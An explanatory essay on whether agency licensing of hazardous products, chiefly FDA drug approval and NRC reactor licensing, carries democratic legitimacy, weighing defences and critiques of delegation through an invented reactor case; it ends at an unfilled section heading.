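# Agency Licensing as Democratic Approval of Hazardous Technologies

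## How a legislature approves a hazardous product through an agency

Under agency licensing, a legislature forbids anyone to build, sell or operate a product until a government agency permits it. This permission is called a license or premarket approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines may be sold, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides which nuclear reactors utilities may build and run. In 2023, members of Congress and others proposed similar licensing for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached.

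Congress passes a statute, and unelected officials then decide, one application at a time, which risks the public will run. Members of Congress rarely vote on a particular drug or reactor. Lawyers and political theorists disagree about how democratically legitimate the officials' decisions are. Some treat them as the public's consent, given through its representatives. Others see them as a way for legislators to avoid hard choices, or think the choice belongs to the president or to the person taking the drug.

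### Why individual consent runs out

A patient offered a new cancer drug can ask the doctor about it and refuse, but people who live downwind of a reactor have no such individual choice. An accident would affect all of them, including those who objected to the plant and children born after it opened. They are risk bearers, the people who would suffer if the product caused harm, whether or not they use it, and it is impossible to get consent from each of them.

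In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have little operating experience with it. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental. Nuclear power, after more than fifty years, is no longer experimental in some respects, though the storage of its waste still is. Some effects of an experimental technology appear only once people use it, so introducing it amounts to an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one. John Danaher, discussing the article on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), observed that we would have insisted on a decade of trials for a cancer drug, yet nobody asked for any before the iPhone went on sale.

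Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, whose engineering-ethics textbook first appeared in 1983, thought the requirement of informed consent in medical experiments should extend to new technologies. Van de Poel doubts that it can. Often nobody can list everyone a technology will affect. Even if somebody could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however much the others stood to gain. The information needed for informed consent may also not exist yet. As a fallback, Martin and Schinzinger proposed that a group with similar interests and similar exposure to the risk consent on behalf of the rest. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous may again be too strict. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent and thinks the requirement then rests on the broader principle of respect for autonomy.

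His own framework has sixteen conditions, derived from four principles of medical ethics (avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy, be just). The eleventh is that "democratically legitimized bodies" should approve the experiment. He concedes that a majority could sacrifice a few people for the common good, and he relies on other conditions to limit this danger. People exposed to the experiment should be able to influence it and withdraw from it. Its hazards and benefits should fall fairly, vulnerable people should get extra protection, and those who suffer irreversible harm should receive compensation. Weightier moral reasons can override any of the sixteen conditions, so an experiment that fails one may still be acceptable.

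Some of these conditions are hard to meet for a reactor. For example, a neighbor who wants to withdraw has to sell the house. Van de Poel also does not say what makes a body democratically legitimized. A parliament presumably qualifies. If an agency of engineers or pharmacologists also qualifies, its legitimacy comes from a parliament.

### From voters to a single license

When a legislature gives an agency the power to make decisions the legislature could have made itself, lawyers call it delegation. In the United States, the authority behind a license is passed down roughly as follows.

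1. Voters elect the legislature. They also elect the president, who appoints the heads of the agencies, usually with the Senate's consent.
2. The legislature decides whether to allow a class of product at all, and on what terms.
3. It writes those terms into an enabling statute, the law that creates the agency's power and sets the standard the agency must apply.
4. The agency turns the standard into detailed rules, normally after inviting public comment.
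5. Agency staff apply the rules to one product, and the agency grants or refuses the license.
6. The agency monitors the product in use, and the license holder must report problems.
7. If the product proves worse than the agency believed, the agency changes, suspends or revokes the license.

Nobody in this sequence has to examine a particular drug or reactor until the fifth step, which is far removed from the voters. Most critics of delegation object to that distance. Monitoring and revocation get less attention, but van de Poel's argument also depends on them. Peter Kroes, in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, points out that people run experiments to learn, which requires close monitoring, and usually under conditions that let them stop. If no one could revoke a license, approving it would take a risk on everyone's behalf with no way to stop.

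### Licensing and its alternatives

Governments have milder ways to deal with dangerous products. These methods differ mainly in what the maker must do before release and when a public body judges the product.

| Form of regulation | What the maker owes before release | When a public body judges the product |
|---|---|---|
| License | Evidence that satisfies the agency, then a wait for its permission | Before release, one product at a time |
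| Registration | Notice that the maker or the product exists | Release requires no judgment |
| Disclosure duty | Information about the product and its risks | Usually only if the information is false or missing |
| Product standard | Compliance with a general rule | When writing the rule, and later on inspection |
| Liability | Nothing in particular | After harm, if a victim sues |

A single statute can require proof of safety before sale for some products and only prohibit harmful or mislabeled versions of others. The US drug law of 1938 required manufacturers to prove a new drug safe before marketing it, as the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs* recounts, but for cosmetics and therapeutic devices it only made dangerous or falsely labeled products illegal. A cosmetics company could therefore sell a product without first proving it safe, and defend it later if challenged.

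When nobody knows whether a product is safe, liability and general bans on dangerous goods allow its sale in the meantime, because someone else must prove the danger. Licensing keeps the product off the market until the seller shows that it is safe. This suits hazards that a court cannot put right afterwards, but it delays useful products as well as harmful ones.

### How the FDA licenses a drug

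The 1938 law followed a poisoning. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections, in the poisonous solvent diethylene glycol and marketed it as a liquid. The company released 240 gallons, and neither it nor its chemist had tested the product for toxicity, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (2018). More than a hundred people died. The patients had agreed to take the medicine, but nobody could have told them the risk because the company had not looked for it. The episode therefore complicates the idea that drugs are the easy case for individual consent.

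Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a manufacturer had to file an application with evidence that a new drug was safe. The application took effect after sixty days unless the government refused it or extended the period, so a drug could in principle reach the market without a reviewer acting on it. Congress changed this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe. Since then, the government has had to approve a new drug before it can be sold, and the manufacturer has had to show that the drug is both safe and effective.

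The evidence of effectiveness must be "substantial", which the 1962 amendments define as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted this definition in *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), and the same wording remains in section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. Congress has since added that one good trial with confirmatory evidence can be enough.

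The company, not the FDA, tests the drug, first in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the agency its results and a plan for human trials. The trials may start thirty days later unless the agency puts them on hold, so an experiment on volunteers still doesn't need the agency's explicit approval. Individual consent works at this stage because the investigators know who the subjects are. Phase 1 trials give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 looks for early signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and its results tend to decide the application.

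That application contains full reports of the investigations, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The statute gives the agency 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees, to approve the drug or offer the applicant a hearing. During the review, the FDA may refer the application to an advisory committee of outside specialists, who discuss it in public and usually vote, but the agency does not have to follow their vote. If the FDA formally refuses the application, the applicant can appeal to a federal court of appeals. Section 355 gives this appeal only to applicants, so a patient who thinks an approval is reckless needs another legal basis to challenge it in court.

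Congress settled some large questions of value in this statute. It decided that an ineffective drug should stay off the market even if it is harmless and people want it. It set a standard of proof that rules out relying on testimonials or a doctor's general impression. It also made "insufficient information" about safety a ground for refusal, so missing evidence counts against the applicant. It did not make the drug's price a ground for refusal.

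But the section never defines "safe", and no drug is free of side effects. A risk of liver failure that a patient with lung cancer might accept would be intolerable in a headache pill. Reviewers therefore have to judge how much harm a given benefit is worth, for whom, and how sure they need to be. Congress told the agency to use a structured framework for weighing benefits and risks, but added that this did not change the criteria for approval. The agency still decides how much weight to give each benefit and risk. It also decides when to accept a measurement such as tumor shrinkage in place of evidence that patients live longer, which the law permits for some serious diseases under a program called accelerated approval.

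The government must withdraw a drug's approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, or if the evidence no longer shows that it works. It must first give notice and the opportunity for a hearing. In an emergency, the health secretary can suspend an approval immediately. The statute forbids the secretary to delegate that power because Congress wanted a cabinet member to be personally accountable for the most drastic step.

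### How the NRC licenses a reactor

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies that obtained licenses from the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission both promoted and regulated the industry until the 1970s, when Congress transferred its regulatory role to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Section 182 of the Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, contains the licensing standard. Applicants must supply whatever information the commission needs to find that the plant will accord with the common defense and security and "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public".

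Originally every plant needed two permissions, one to build and another to operate. An early dispute over how much the agency had to know at the first stage began in 1956, when a consortium of utilities applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026) recount in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* that the Atomic Energy Commission's own expert committee reported that it lacked the information to tell whether the reactor could run safely, and that the commission issued a conditional construction permit anyway. A labor union sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The Court held that Congress had planned a step-by-step procedure and that the commission would still have to make a positive finding of safety before it licensed operation. Justice William O. Douglas objected in dissent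 that once a company has invested millions in a plant, the momentum is in its favor. His objection is a version of a difficulty that van de Poel takes from David Collingridge. People can still change a technology early on, when they do not know its effects, but it has become hard to change by the time they do.

According to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, 98 percent of the nuclear plants now operating in the country were licensed through the two-step route. Since 1989 the NRC has also offered a combined license, which covers both construction and operation. The license lists inspections, tests and acceptance criteria, and the NRC must find that the plant meets those criteria before it runs. An applicant can also use a site or a standard design that the NRC has approved in advance. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* lists as an advantage that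 issues settled in those earlier proceedings stay closed at the combined-license stage. This helps the applicant, but a resident who first hears of the project when a company applies to build it may find that the design was debated elsewhere years earlier.

On either route, the NRC staff study the site, the surrounding population, the design, its response to hypothetical accidents and the emergency plans, then publish a safety evaluation. A separate review covers the environment. The application then goes to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which has up to 15 technical experts. Congress made the committee a statutory body in 1957 in response to the Michigan affair. It must review every application to build or operate a commercial reactor, and its report is public unless classified. The committee only advises, and if it disagrees with the staff, the commissioners decide. Its advice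 has still changed designs. Bowen and colleagues describe its 1959 review of a plant at Piqua with a novel reactor that used an organic coolant. The committee would not consider the project free of undue public hazard without a more substantial containment system, and the applicant agreed to install one.

Neighbors can take part in licensing through hearings. Another part of *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires the commission to grant a hearing to any person whose interest a licensing proceeding may affect, and to admit that person as a party. The right is narrower before a combined-license plant loads fuel. A challenger must then show at the outset that the plant fails, or will fail, specific acceptance criteria, and what the safety consequences would be.

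The commission must also hold a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody asks for one. The Act does not define "hearing", and for decades the agency used the hearing to check its staff's finished review. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), in the Federal Register, now makes it a public session that the staff run near the proposed site, ideally about a month after they accept the application. Members of the public may speak for five minutes at a time and have two weeks to send written comments, but they cannot vote on the permit or veto it.

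A recent example is the 300-megawatt reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, wants to build at Clinch River in Tennessee. The utility obtained an early site permit in 2019, and the NRC began reviewing its construction application in July 2025. The NRC's staff completed their safety evaluation in June 2026, the public hearing took place in August, and the NRC issued the construction permit in September (*NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026). Because the application predated the new hearing policy, residents spoke after the staff had finished their safety evaluation. The utility still needs an operating license before it can load fuel.

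The Atomic Energy Act allows private companies to run reactors, requires a positive finding of safety before any plant operates, and has independent experts report publicly on safety. It also sets some economic policy. If applicants compete for a limited opportunity, the commission must prefer plants in areas where power is expensive. But the Act gives very little guidance on the main question, which is how safe a plant must be. It calls for "adequate" protection without specifying a tolerable accident rate, a maximum dose to the public, or any other number, so the commission has had to define the term through its rules and decisions.

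The FDA weighs a drug's risks to patients against its possible benefits to the same patients. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's adequate-protection finding instead concerns whether the people near a plant are safe enough, while the electricity may go to customers far away. The commission does consider a plant's benefits in its environmental review, but the procedure has no step for asking the neighbors whether they accept the exchange.

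The NRC's powers continue after licensing. It can revoke a license for a false statement in the application, for a breach of the rules, or because it learns of conditions that would have justified refusing the license. The terms of every license can also change if Congress amends the Act or the commission amends its rules, so an operator can be required to meet safety standards adopted after it applied.

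### Who heads the two agencies

Section 355 gives its powers to the secretary of health and human services, a cabinet member, but in practice the FDA commissioner exercises most of them. The president appoints the commissioner with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the commissioner at any time. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May 2026, days after reports that President Trump had approved a plan to fire him, according to Scientific American's *Trump's FDA Commissioner Marty Makary resigns*. The agency has had only acting heads since, and the latest, Sara Brenner, took over on November 30. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026), judged it increasingly unlikely that the Senate would confirm a permanent commissioner before the president's term ends. If it does not, elected legislators will continue to lack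 one of their ways to approve the officials who license drugs.

Congress designed the NRC differently, as an independent agency led by five commissioners who serve staggered five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party, and by statute the president may remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A voter who dislikes a drug approval can blame the president, who could have replaced the FDA commissioner. Congress deliberately weakened that connection for reactor licenses so that safety findings would not change with elections. How far the design still works this way is disputed. Bowen and colleagues write that the Trump administration has broadly challenged the commission's independence.

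## The view that an agency's license carries democratic authority

The commissioners who decide whether a reactor is safe enough are not elected, and Congress made them hard to dismiss. Many lawyers and philosophers still think a license from such officials can carry democratic authority, so that even a neighbor who thinks the license is a mistake has reason to accept it as the public's decision. They give at least five different accounts of where that authority comes from, and a license that satisfies one can fail another.

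An invented case helps to separate them. A utility applies to build a reactor, and the NRC's staff estimate the chance of a large release of radiation at two in a million per year. A second barrier around the reactor would halve that chance and cost $50 million. Many neighbors want the barrier, but the utility says the plant is safe enough without it. The commissioners judge that two in a million counts as "adequate protection" and license the plant without the barrier.

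### Carrying out the legislature's decision

The oldest defense is that Congress makes the choice, and the agency only finds the facts and applies the choice to them. The political scientist Mathew McCubbins traces the idea to social contract theory, which holds that only the consent of the governed, expressed through an elected legislature, can justify government coercion. Unelected officials should therefore have as little discretion as possible.

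Richard Stewart called this the "transmission belt" model in his 1975 article *The Reformation of American Administrative Law*, which described and criticized it. Stewart later wrote in the *New York University Law Review* that the traditional core of administrative law makes agencies follow fair procedures, stay within their statutory authority and respect private rights. William O. Douglas, who would later dissent in the Michigan reactor case, described an official's corresponding duty when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. Douglas (1938) said in a speech that his job was to administer the laws as written, whether or not he agreed with them, and not to nullify them by inaction or "trade out at the conference table decisions made in legislative halls".

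On this account, a license is legitimate if the statute settles the question, the agency has the facts right, and a court could catch a departure from the statute, but not if officials substitute a policy of their own. The FDA's refusal of a drug supported only by testimonials easily meets this test, because Congress itself decided that testimonials were not enough. The reactor license is harder to justify because Congress never chose between a risk of one in a million and a risk of two in a million. The commissioners can show that they asked the question in the Act, but they had to answer it themselves.

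A more precise statute would not entirely solve the problem. In *A Civic Republican Justification for the Bureaucratic State*, the law professor Mark Seidenfeld (1992) gives the example of a 1970 law that required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to keep toxic substances in workplaces at the lowest feasible level. Strict enforcement would often have cost a great deal for a small gain in health. The agency responded by not opening proceedings on many of the substances, the nullification by inaction that Douglas warned against.

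Defenders can make a weaker claim, that Congress deliberately chose a vague word and also chose who would make it precise. UConn School of Law's *Bureaucracy and Democracy* covers a lecture by the legal scholar Anya Bernstein, who argues that elections keep changing the governing coalition, so past democratic decisions need custodians to keep them effective and current. On this reading, Congress decided in 1954 that reactors could run if a specialist body found them adequately safe, and the license carries out that decision. Some critics reply that a legislature may not delegate such a choice at all. Even if it may, the weaker claim shows only that Congress picked the commissioners to judge the risk. The other four accounts try to explain why the commissioners' judgment deserves acceptance.

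### Knowing more than the legislature

James Landis helped design the SEC and chaired it before becoming dean of Harvard Law School. In *The Administrative Process* (1938), he accepted that agencies make policy and thought the country was better off for it. He called the administrative process "our generation's answer to the inadequacy of the judicial and the legislative processes" (quoted in Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government*, 2015). Judges saw an industry one lawsuit at a time and legislators had little time for it, while an agency's staff worked on it every day. Landis also preferred to have detailed standards written in a quiet conference room, away from the turmoil of a legislature.

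*Administrative Policies and the Courts*, one of the book's four lectures, appeared separately and deals with who should make the final decision on the facts. Landis noted that American judges accepted the findings of inexperienced jurors if substantial evidence supported them, yet sometimes insisted on redoing the findings of trained specialists. He thought a judge could settle whether someone was a citizen, because the record was short and the question needed little expertise. A dispute over New York telephone rates, however, had produced a record of 36,893 pages, excluding exhibits. A reactor's safety case is much more like the telephone dispute.

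Landis thought judges should defer to specialists who were kept in check by fair procedures, and he observed that agencies with a reputation for fairness and thoroughness already got more deference. By this standard, the reactor license is legitimate if qualified people based it on the evidence after a fair proceeding, without political pressure such as a senator phoning the commissioners to get the barrier dropped.

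Seidenfeld finds that the New Deal view tacitly assumes that anyone with the agency's information and training would agree with the agency. On that assumption, the experts' decisions are democratic as well as efficient, because the experts do what the people would want if they knew more.

That is plausible for the estimate of two in a million, but much less so for the judgment that two in a million is acceptable. In a letter published in 1982 in the AEI Journal on Government and Society, the writer argued that an agency's expert may work out what each reduction in a hazard would cost, but should not choose how much society spends on it. That choice belongs to officeholders whom voters can punish. The defense's favorite analogy also fails to justify leaving this choice to experts. *Models of Regulation* (1982) quotes Stewart's description of the expert model, in which people under an administrator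 are no more exposed to arbitrary will than patients in the care of a skilled doctor. But a patient usually wants the same thing as the doctor and can refuse treatment, while a utility's neighbors want something different from the utility and can't refuse the hazard.

More broadly, Cuéllar sees no obvious reason why agencies, if they make law, should escape the trade-offs that politicians have to make, and he thinks Landis never properly addressed this. Daniel Rodriguez and Barry Weingast (2015) call the picture of a neutral, technocratic New Deal agency "no longer tenable".

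A follower of Landis can answer that the estimate and the judgment are hard to separate. Whether a risk of two in a million is tolerable depends partly on how the accident would unfold and how reliable the estimate is, and the specialists understand both best. That is a good reason to let them advise on the acceptable level of risk, but a weaker reason to let them set it.

Landis himself grew less confident. In *Report on Regulatory Agencies to the President-Elect*, Landis (1960) told John F. Kennedy that the Federal Power Commission expected to need 13 years to clear its pending gas-rate cases. With the new cases it expected, it could not catch up until 2043, even with three times the staff. He also reported that Congress had made its standards for agencies so loose that they often had little to guide them except their own idea of the public interest. He still thought the agencies essential,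 and recommended better appointees and better coordination.

### Following the voters

If expertise cannot remove the value judgment, perhaps an official who answers to current voters should make it. In *Prodelegation* (1985), the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that administrators should make political decisions, and that broad delegation can make government more responsive to the electorate. Voters often choose members of Congress for what they do for the district, but choose a president more for the general direction of policy. A president can change little if old statutes have already fixed every detail.

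If Congress had written a maximum accident rate into the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, the number would have reflected what engineers knew and voters feared that year, and it would have remained binding until a later Congress changed it. A phrase such as "adequate protection" lets officials appointed after a more recent election adjust the standard.

Mashaw did not think officials should simply do whatever is popular. In a passage that Seidenfeld quotes, he pointed out that administrative law keeps administrators within their jurisdiction and requires them to be consistent, explain themselves, and hear from the people affected. It also shields them from members of Congress who want to trade favors. A license is therefore legitimate if the statute leaves room for the choice, the agency followed these rules, and the choice fits priorities that voters have recently endorsed. It loses legitimacy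 if officials keep a policy the electorate has rejected, or bend it for a well-connected applicant.

The example could also include a presidential candidate who promised cheaper nuclear power and won, with commissioners appointed since the election supplying the votes to drop the barrier. Mashaw would count this in the license's favor. In Landis's 1938 view, it would be the kind of influence that an independent commission should keep out.

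An election is a blunt way to decide about a barrier, however, because people vote for a president over taxes, wars and much else, and the result doesn't show whether they approve of one reactor. Mashaw's argument compares agencies with Congress, so he can answer that a congressional election is no better as a referendum on reactor safety. (Some writers go further and argue that the president should direct the agencies' decisions.) Mashaw's answer does less for the few thousand people who would live beside the plant. A national majority that wants cheap electricity can outvote them, and a more responsive agency would respond to the majority.

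### Reasoning in public

Seidenfeld doubts that counting preferences can make a decision legitimate. He draws on civic republicanism, a political theory that says government acts legitimately only if it serves a common good that citizens have worked out by deliberating together. Unlike negotiators, who trade to get what they already want, people who deliberate try to persuade each other, and some of them change their minds.

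He thinks agencies are better placed for this than the other branches because members of Congress are too exposed to organized interests and judges are too remote from the public. His example is military base closures. Almost everyone agreed that the country had too many bases, but Congress could not close any because too many members feared losing one in their own district. A special commission was able to close bases, taking into account defense needs, efficiency and the harm to local economies.

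Seidenfeld's conditions for legitimacy concern how the agency decides. Everyone the decision might affect must have a meaningful chance to take part. Officials must weigh arguments by how persuasive they are, not by who makes them or how many people agree with them. They must then explain how the decision serves the public. A court should check that explanation, standing in for a knowledgeable citizen whom the agency has to persuade.

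Suppose the neighbors of the invented reactor argue that the evacuation plan assumes every household has a car. If the commissioners ignore this and report only that a risk of two in a million meets their threshold, the license is illegitimate, even if the threshold is sensible. If they answer the point and explain openly why they think the remaining risk is worth running, they have given the neighbors what Seidenfeld thinks they are owed, even if the neighbors lose.

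Seidenfeld also explains why officials might avoid such candor. In the *Benzene* case of 1980, the Supreme Court required the secretary of labor to find that benzene posed a significant risk before imposing a strict limit on it. Science often cannot settle whether a low dose of a toxic substance is a significant risk, so he argues that the easiest way to satisfy the judges is to present a policy judgment as a technical finding. Commissioners would be doing the same thing if they presented "two in a million is adequate" as an engineering finding.

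In *Democratic Autonomy*, the philosopher Henry Richardson worries about domination by bureaucrats. He holds that officials choose some of the ends of policy, not only the means. The phrase "adequate protection" illustrates this, since whoever makes it precise also decides part of what the public is aiming for. Richardson does not think cost-benefit analysis can settle that, because it is a method for pursuing ends, and the ends are what people disagree about. He wants citizens to reach reasonable compromises through deliberation that is fair and aims at the truth. For a reactor, this would make the earlier rulemaking more important than the licensing hearing, because the public could help decide what "adequate" means during the rulemaking, whereas a five-minute speech at the hearing comes too late to affect that decision.

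Both writers' arguments depend on who turns up to speak. A utility can pay engineers and lawyers for years, while most neighbors can spare only an evening or two. After everyone has spoken, the officials still decide. *Kantian democracy and public administration*, a critique of the philosopher Chiara Cordelli's theory of legitimate bureaucracy, argues from a similar worry that once we object to bureaucrats deciding unilaterally, it may be hard to avoid the view that democracy requires abolishing the bureaucratic state.

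Seidenfeld would reform it instead. He wants agencies to involve the public while they are still forming a policy, and members of Congress and White House staff to disclose their dealings with agencies. He admits that some coercion will remain, since he does not expect a whole society to agree even on basic principles. But he thinks coercion is more just when it follows a real exchange of reasons than when it results from bargaining between factions. This reply is more convincing for general rules than for individual licenses, since the NRC may have settled the design questions before a plant's neighbors hear of it.

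### Favoring nobody

The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon notes that the winners of an election govern in the name of the whole people, although only a majority, or less, chose them. In *Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that an independent authority can also represent the whole people, by making sure that no party or interest controls it. He calls this the legitimacy of impartiality. Unlike an elected government, which gains legitimacy for a term, an independent authority has to keep earning it through its conduct. Stephen Turner and Mazur (2025) group him with the philosopher Joseph Heath as writers who take seriously how far governing has separated from electoral and legislative politics.

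Heath's book *The Machinery of Government* (2020) addresses a puzzle about civil servants, who are supposed to be politically neutral but often can't do their jobs without some idea of the public interest, which may differ from the elected government's. Heath looks for the answer in the limits that liberalism places on popular rule. Antoine Verret-Hamelin's *La vocation libérale du bureaucrate* (2021) summarizes the book as arguing that a powerful administration can be legitimate provided that it protects liberalism's founding principles.

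Heath treats cost-benefit analysis as an expression of liberal neutrality, whereas Richardson finds it inadequate. In Heath's view, officials should use the value people place on avoiding a risk rather than their own feelings about nuclear power. Economists estimate that value from evidence such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

Over sixty years, the barrier would lower the chance of a large release from the invented reactor by about sixty in a million. If such a release would do $100 billion of harm, counting deaths and illness, the barrier prevents an expected loss of $6 million and costs $50 million. Commissioners who drop it for this reason have not favored the utility, provided they would do the same for any applicant. They would have favored the utility if they had valued lives near this plant less than lives elsewhere, or if one of them hoped for a job with the utility.

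On the transmission account, a license granted by the same reasoning would lack democratic authority. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the commission may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but may when deciding whether to demand more. An official who uses Heath's method to decide what adequate protection requires is impartial but disobeys the statute as the court read it.

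The neighbors may doubt that the method is neutral. It adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them, so savings for distant customers can outweigh a danger to people nearby. Rich people will also pay more than poor people to avoid a risk because they have more money. An agency can soften the second problem by using one value for everyone, but that is itself a moral choice. Defenders can reply that every way of setting a safety standard involves such a choice, and that a published method applied to everyone at least makes the choice visible and leaves less room for favoritism than an official's intuition. That seems right, but it supports using the method more than it supports letting the result settle the matter.

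### The facts these accounts rely on

These arguments all rely on claims about how legislators, judges and agencies behave, so none of them can show from theory alone that a real license is legitimate.

The transmission account depends partly on legislators being able to correct an agency that goes wrong. If they can't, Congress's silence can't be treated as approval, and the account loses most of its force. Correction takes more than the legal power to pass a new statute, because members of Congress also have to notice the problem and agree on a remedy, ideally before construction is far along. Seidenfeld concedes that Congress seldom overrides agencies directly. His example of a successful override is from 1974, when Congress rescinded a rule that had led most carmakers to build cars that would not start until the driver buckled up. He puts more trust in the committees that control agency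 budgets. Landis wrote in 1960 that delegations, once made, "are rarely recalled or retracted". Corrections might be rare because Congress is content or because it can't agree on them, and counting overrides doesn't show which.

Another claim is that courts can check the agency. For this to be true, a person endangered by the license must be able to sue, and judges must be able to tell a real explanation from a technical-sounding excuse. Landis's and Seidenfeld's arguments conflict here, because a longer and more technical record strengthens Landis's case for deferring to the agency and makes it harder for a judge to act as Seidenfeld's knowledgeable citizen.

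All five accounts also depend on the agency judging competently. Suppose the staff's estimate for the invented reactor is too low by a factor of a hundred, and the true chance of a large release is one in 5,000 per year. The $50 million barrier would then prevent an expected loss of $600 million. Even if the commissioners had held an open hearing, answered every objection and favored nobody, they would still have exposed the neighbors to a danger that no one had knowingly accepted on their behalf.

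## The view that delegation lets legislators avoid the decision

Critics of delegation think legislators write vague statutes largely so that they can press an agency to demand less of a company and still blame the agency after an accident. In the case of the invented reactor, a member of Congress could have complained to the commissioners, on the utility's behalf, that they were asking too much. After an accident a year later, the same member could truthfully tell the reactor's neighbors that Congress had voted for "adequate protection" and that the commissioners had dropped the second barrier.

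### Taking the credit and shifting the blame

The political scientist Theodore Lowi made an early version of this argument in *The End of Liberalism* (1969). He thought Congress had largely stopped making law. It would name a problem, create an agency, and leave the agency to work out the policy with the best-organized groups, often including the industry it was supposed to regulate. Lowi called this interest-group liberalism. It looked open because officials consulted whoever turned up, but citizens had no clear rule they could hold anyone to. He wanted courts to strike down statutes that lacked clear standards, and he wanted the statutes that create agencies to expire after five or ten years so that Congress would have to reconsider them.

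The law professor David Schoenbrod, who helped found the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, reached a similar view as a litigator. He recalls in the Cato Institute's *Administrative Rulemaking* that seeing how delegation works made him question whether it serves the public. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was years late in protecting young children from leaded gasoline. Schoenbrod (1999) argues in *Delegation and Democracy* that Congress would have acted sooner if it had been unable to leave the problem to the agency.

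Schoenbrod's book *Power Without Responsibility* (1993) examines the Clean Air Act of 1970, which passed almost unanimously. Any member could vote for clean air without voting to impose costs on a particular factory. In one of the few provisions that members fought over, Congress itself told polluters what to do, requiring carmakers to cut three pollutants from new cars by 90 percent. Schoenbrod infers that specific duties force a public fight. If a bill limits a plant to X pounds of sulfur, someone can move to change X to Y, members have to vote, and local newspapers report how they voted. If an agency picks the number, members can quietly help constituents on both sides of the dispute without leaving a record.

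The argument also applies to drugs. Congress has promised medicines that are safe and effective. Its members can attack the FDA both for approving a harmful drug and for keeping a useful one from patients, without ever having voted on how much harm is acceptable. But Schoenbrod does not think all delegation is equally bad. In an interview with LegBranch, he said that under an older kind of delegation, the agency received much of the credit as well as the blame, which gave it political reasons to do a decent job. His main example of blame-shifting dates from 1970, after the drug law of 1938 and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

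Mashaw, the defender of broad delegation, replied that specific statutes would not help voters much, because voters do not read bills and legislators can mislead them about a detailed law as easily as about a vague one. The Clean Air Act runs to hundreds of pages, and Mashaw suspected that most of what would surprise citizens was in the technical provisions. He thought voters judge a representative by general outlook and could vote out one who delegates too much. Schoenbrod answered that people learn about hard choices from floor fights, not from statutes, and that they cannot vote against delegation when nearly every candidate practices it.

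The fight over car emissions supports Schoenbrod's claim that legislators find specific duties harder to vote for, but it is weaker evidence that they delegate to escape blame. Postell (2023), reviewing political science research on delegation, calls the usual explanation of ignorance and blame-shifting only partial. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, in *Delegating Powers* (1999), found that Congress gave agencies less discretion when the other party held the presidency. If members mainly wanted someone to blame, an agency under the other party's president would have been ideal, so the finding suggests that they also care about what the agency will decide.

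### Whether Congress could write the rules itself

Defenders of delegation also say that legislators cannot foresee technical detail. In 1954, Congress could not have written a containment rule for the organic-cooled reactor that the advisory committee examined five years later. Schoenbrod replies that Congress can hire experts too, and that it could use simpler rules. In 1990, Congress capped the total emissions that cause acid rain, divided the allowances among power plants by a formula, and let the plants trade them. This one rule covered every plant and cut pollution for less money than people had predicted.

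His own test requires Congress to enact the rules of private conduct but lets agencies and courts interpret and apply them. A reactor statute could come close to meeting it. Congress could forbid any plant whose chance of a large release exceeds one in a million per year, and leave the NRC to estimate whether a design complies. Congress would then have decided what risk is acceptable, although an NRC under pressure could still produce an optimistic estimate. Such a statute would be harder to write for drugs, because the tolerable risk differs by disease. Congress would need to set thousands of limits, or write a formula so general that the FDA would again be deciding what risk is acceptable.

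In the Cato Institute's *Restoring Representative Government* (2025), Schoenbrod concedes that the economy now depends on far more federal rules than Congress could vote on. He proposes that agencies send only their major new rules to Congress, which would have to vote on each by a short deadline. A license for one plant is not a rule of that kind, so Congress would vote on the safety standard but still not on whether to license a particular reactor.

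A court that rejects a delegation may also leave the public with less protection. If judges struck down the NRC's licensing power but left the ban on unlicensed reactors in force, nobody could build a reactor. If the ban fell as well, anyone could build one without federal permission until Congress passed a new law. When no statute yet covers a technology, anyone can build it without federal permission until Congress acts.

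### The claim that the power itself is unlawful

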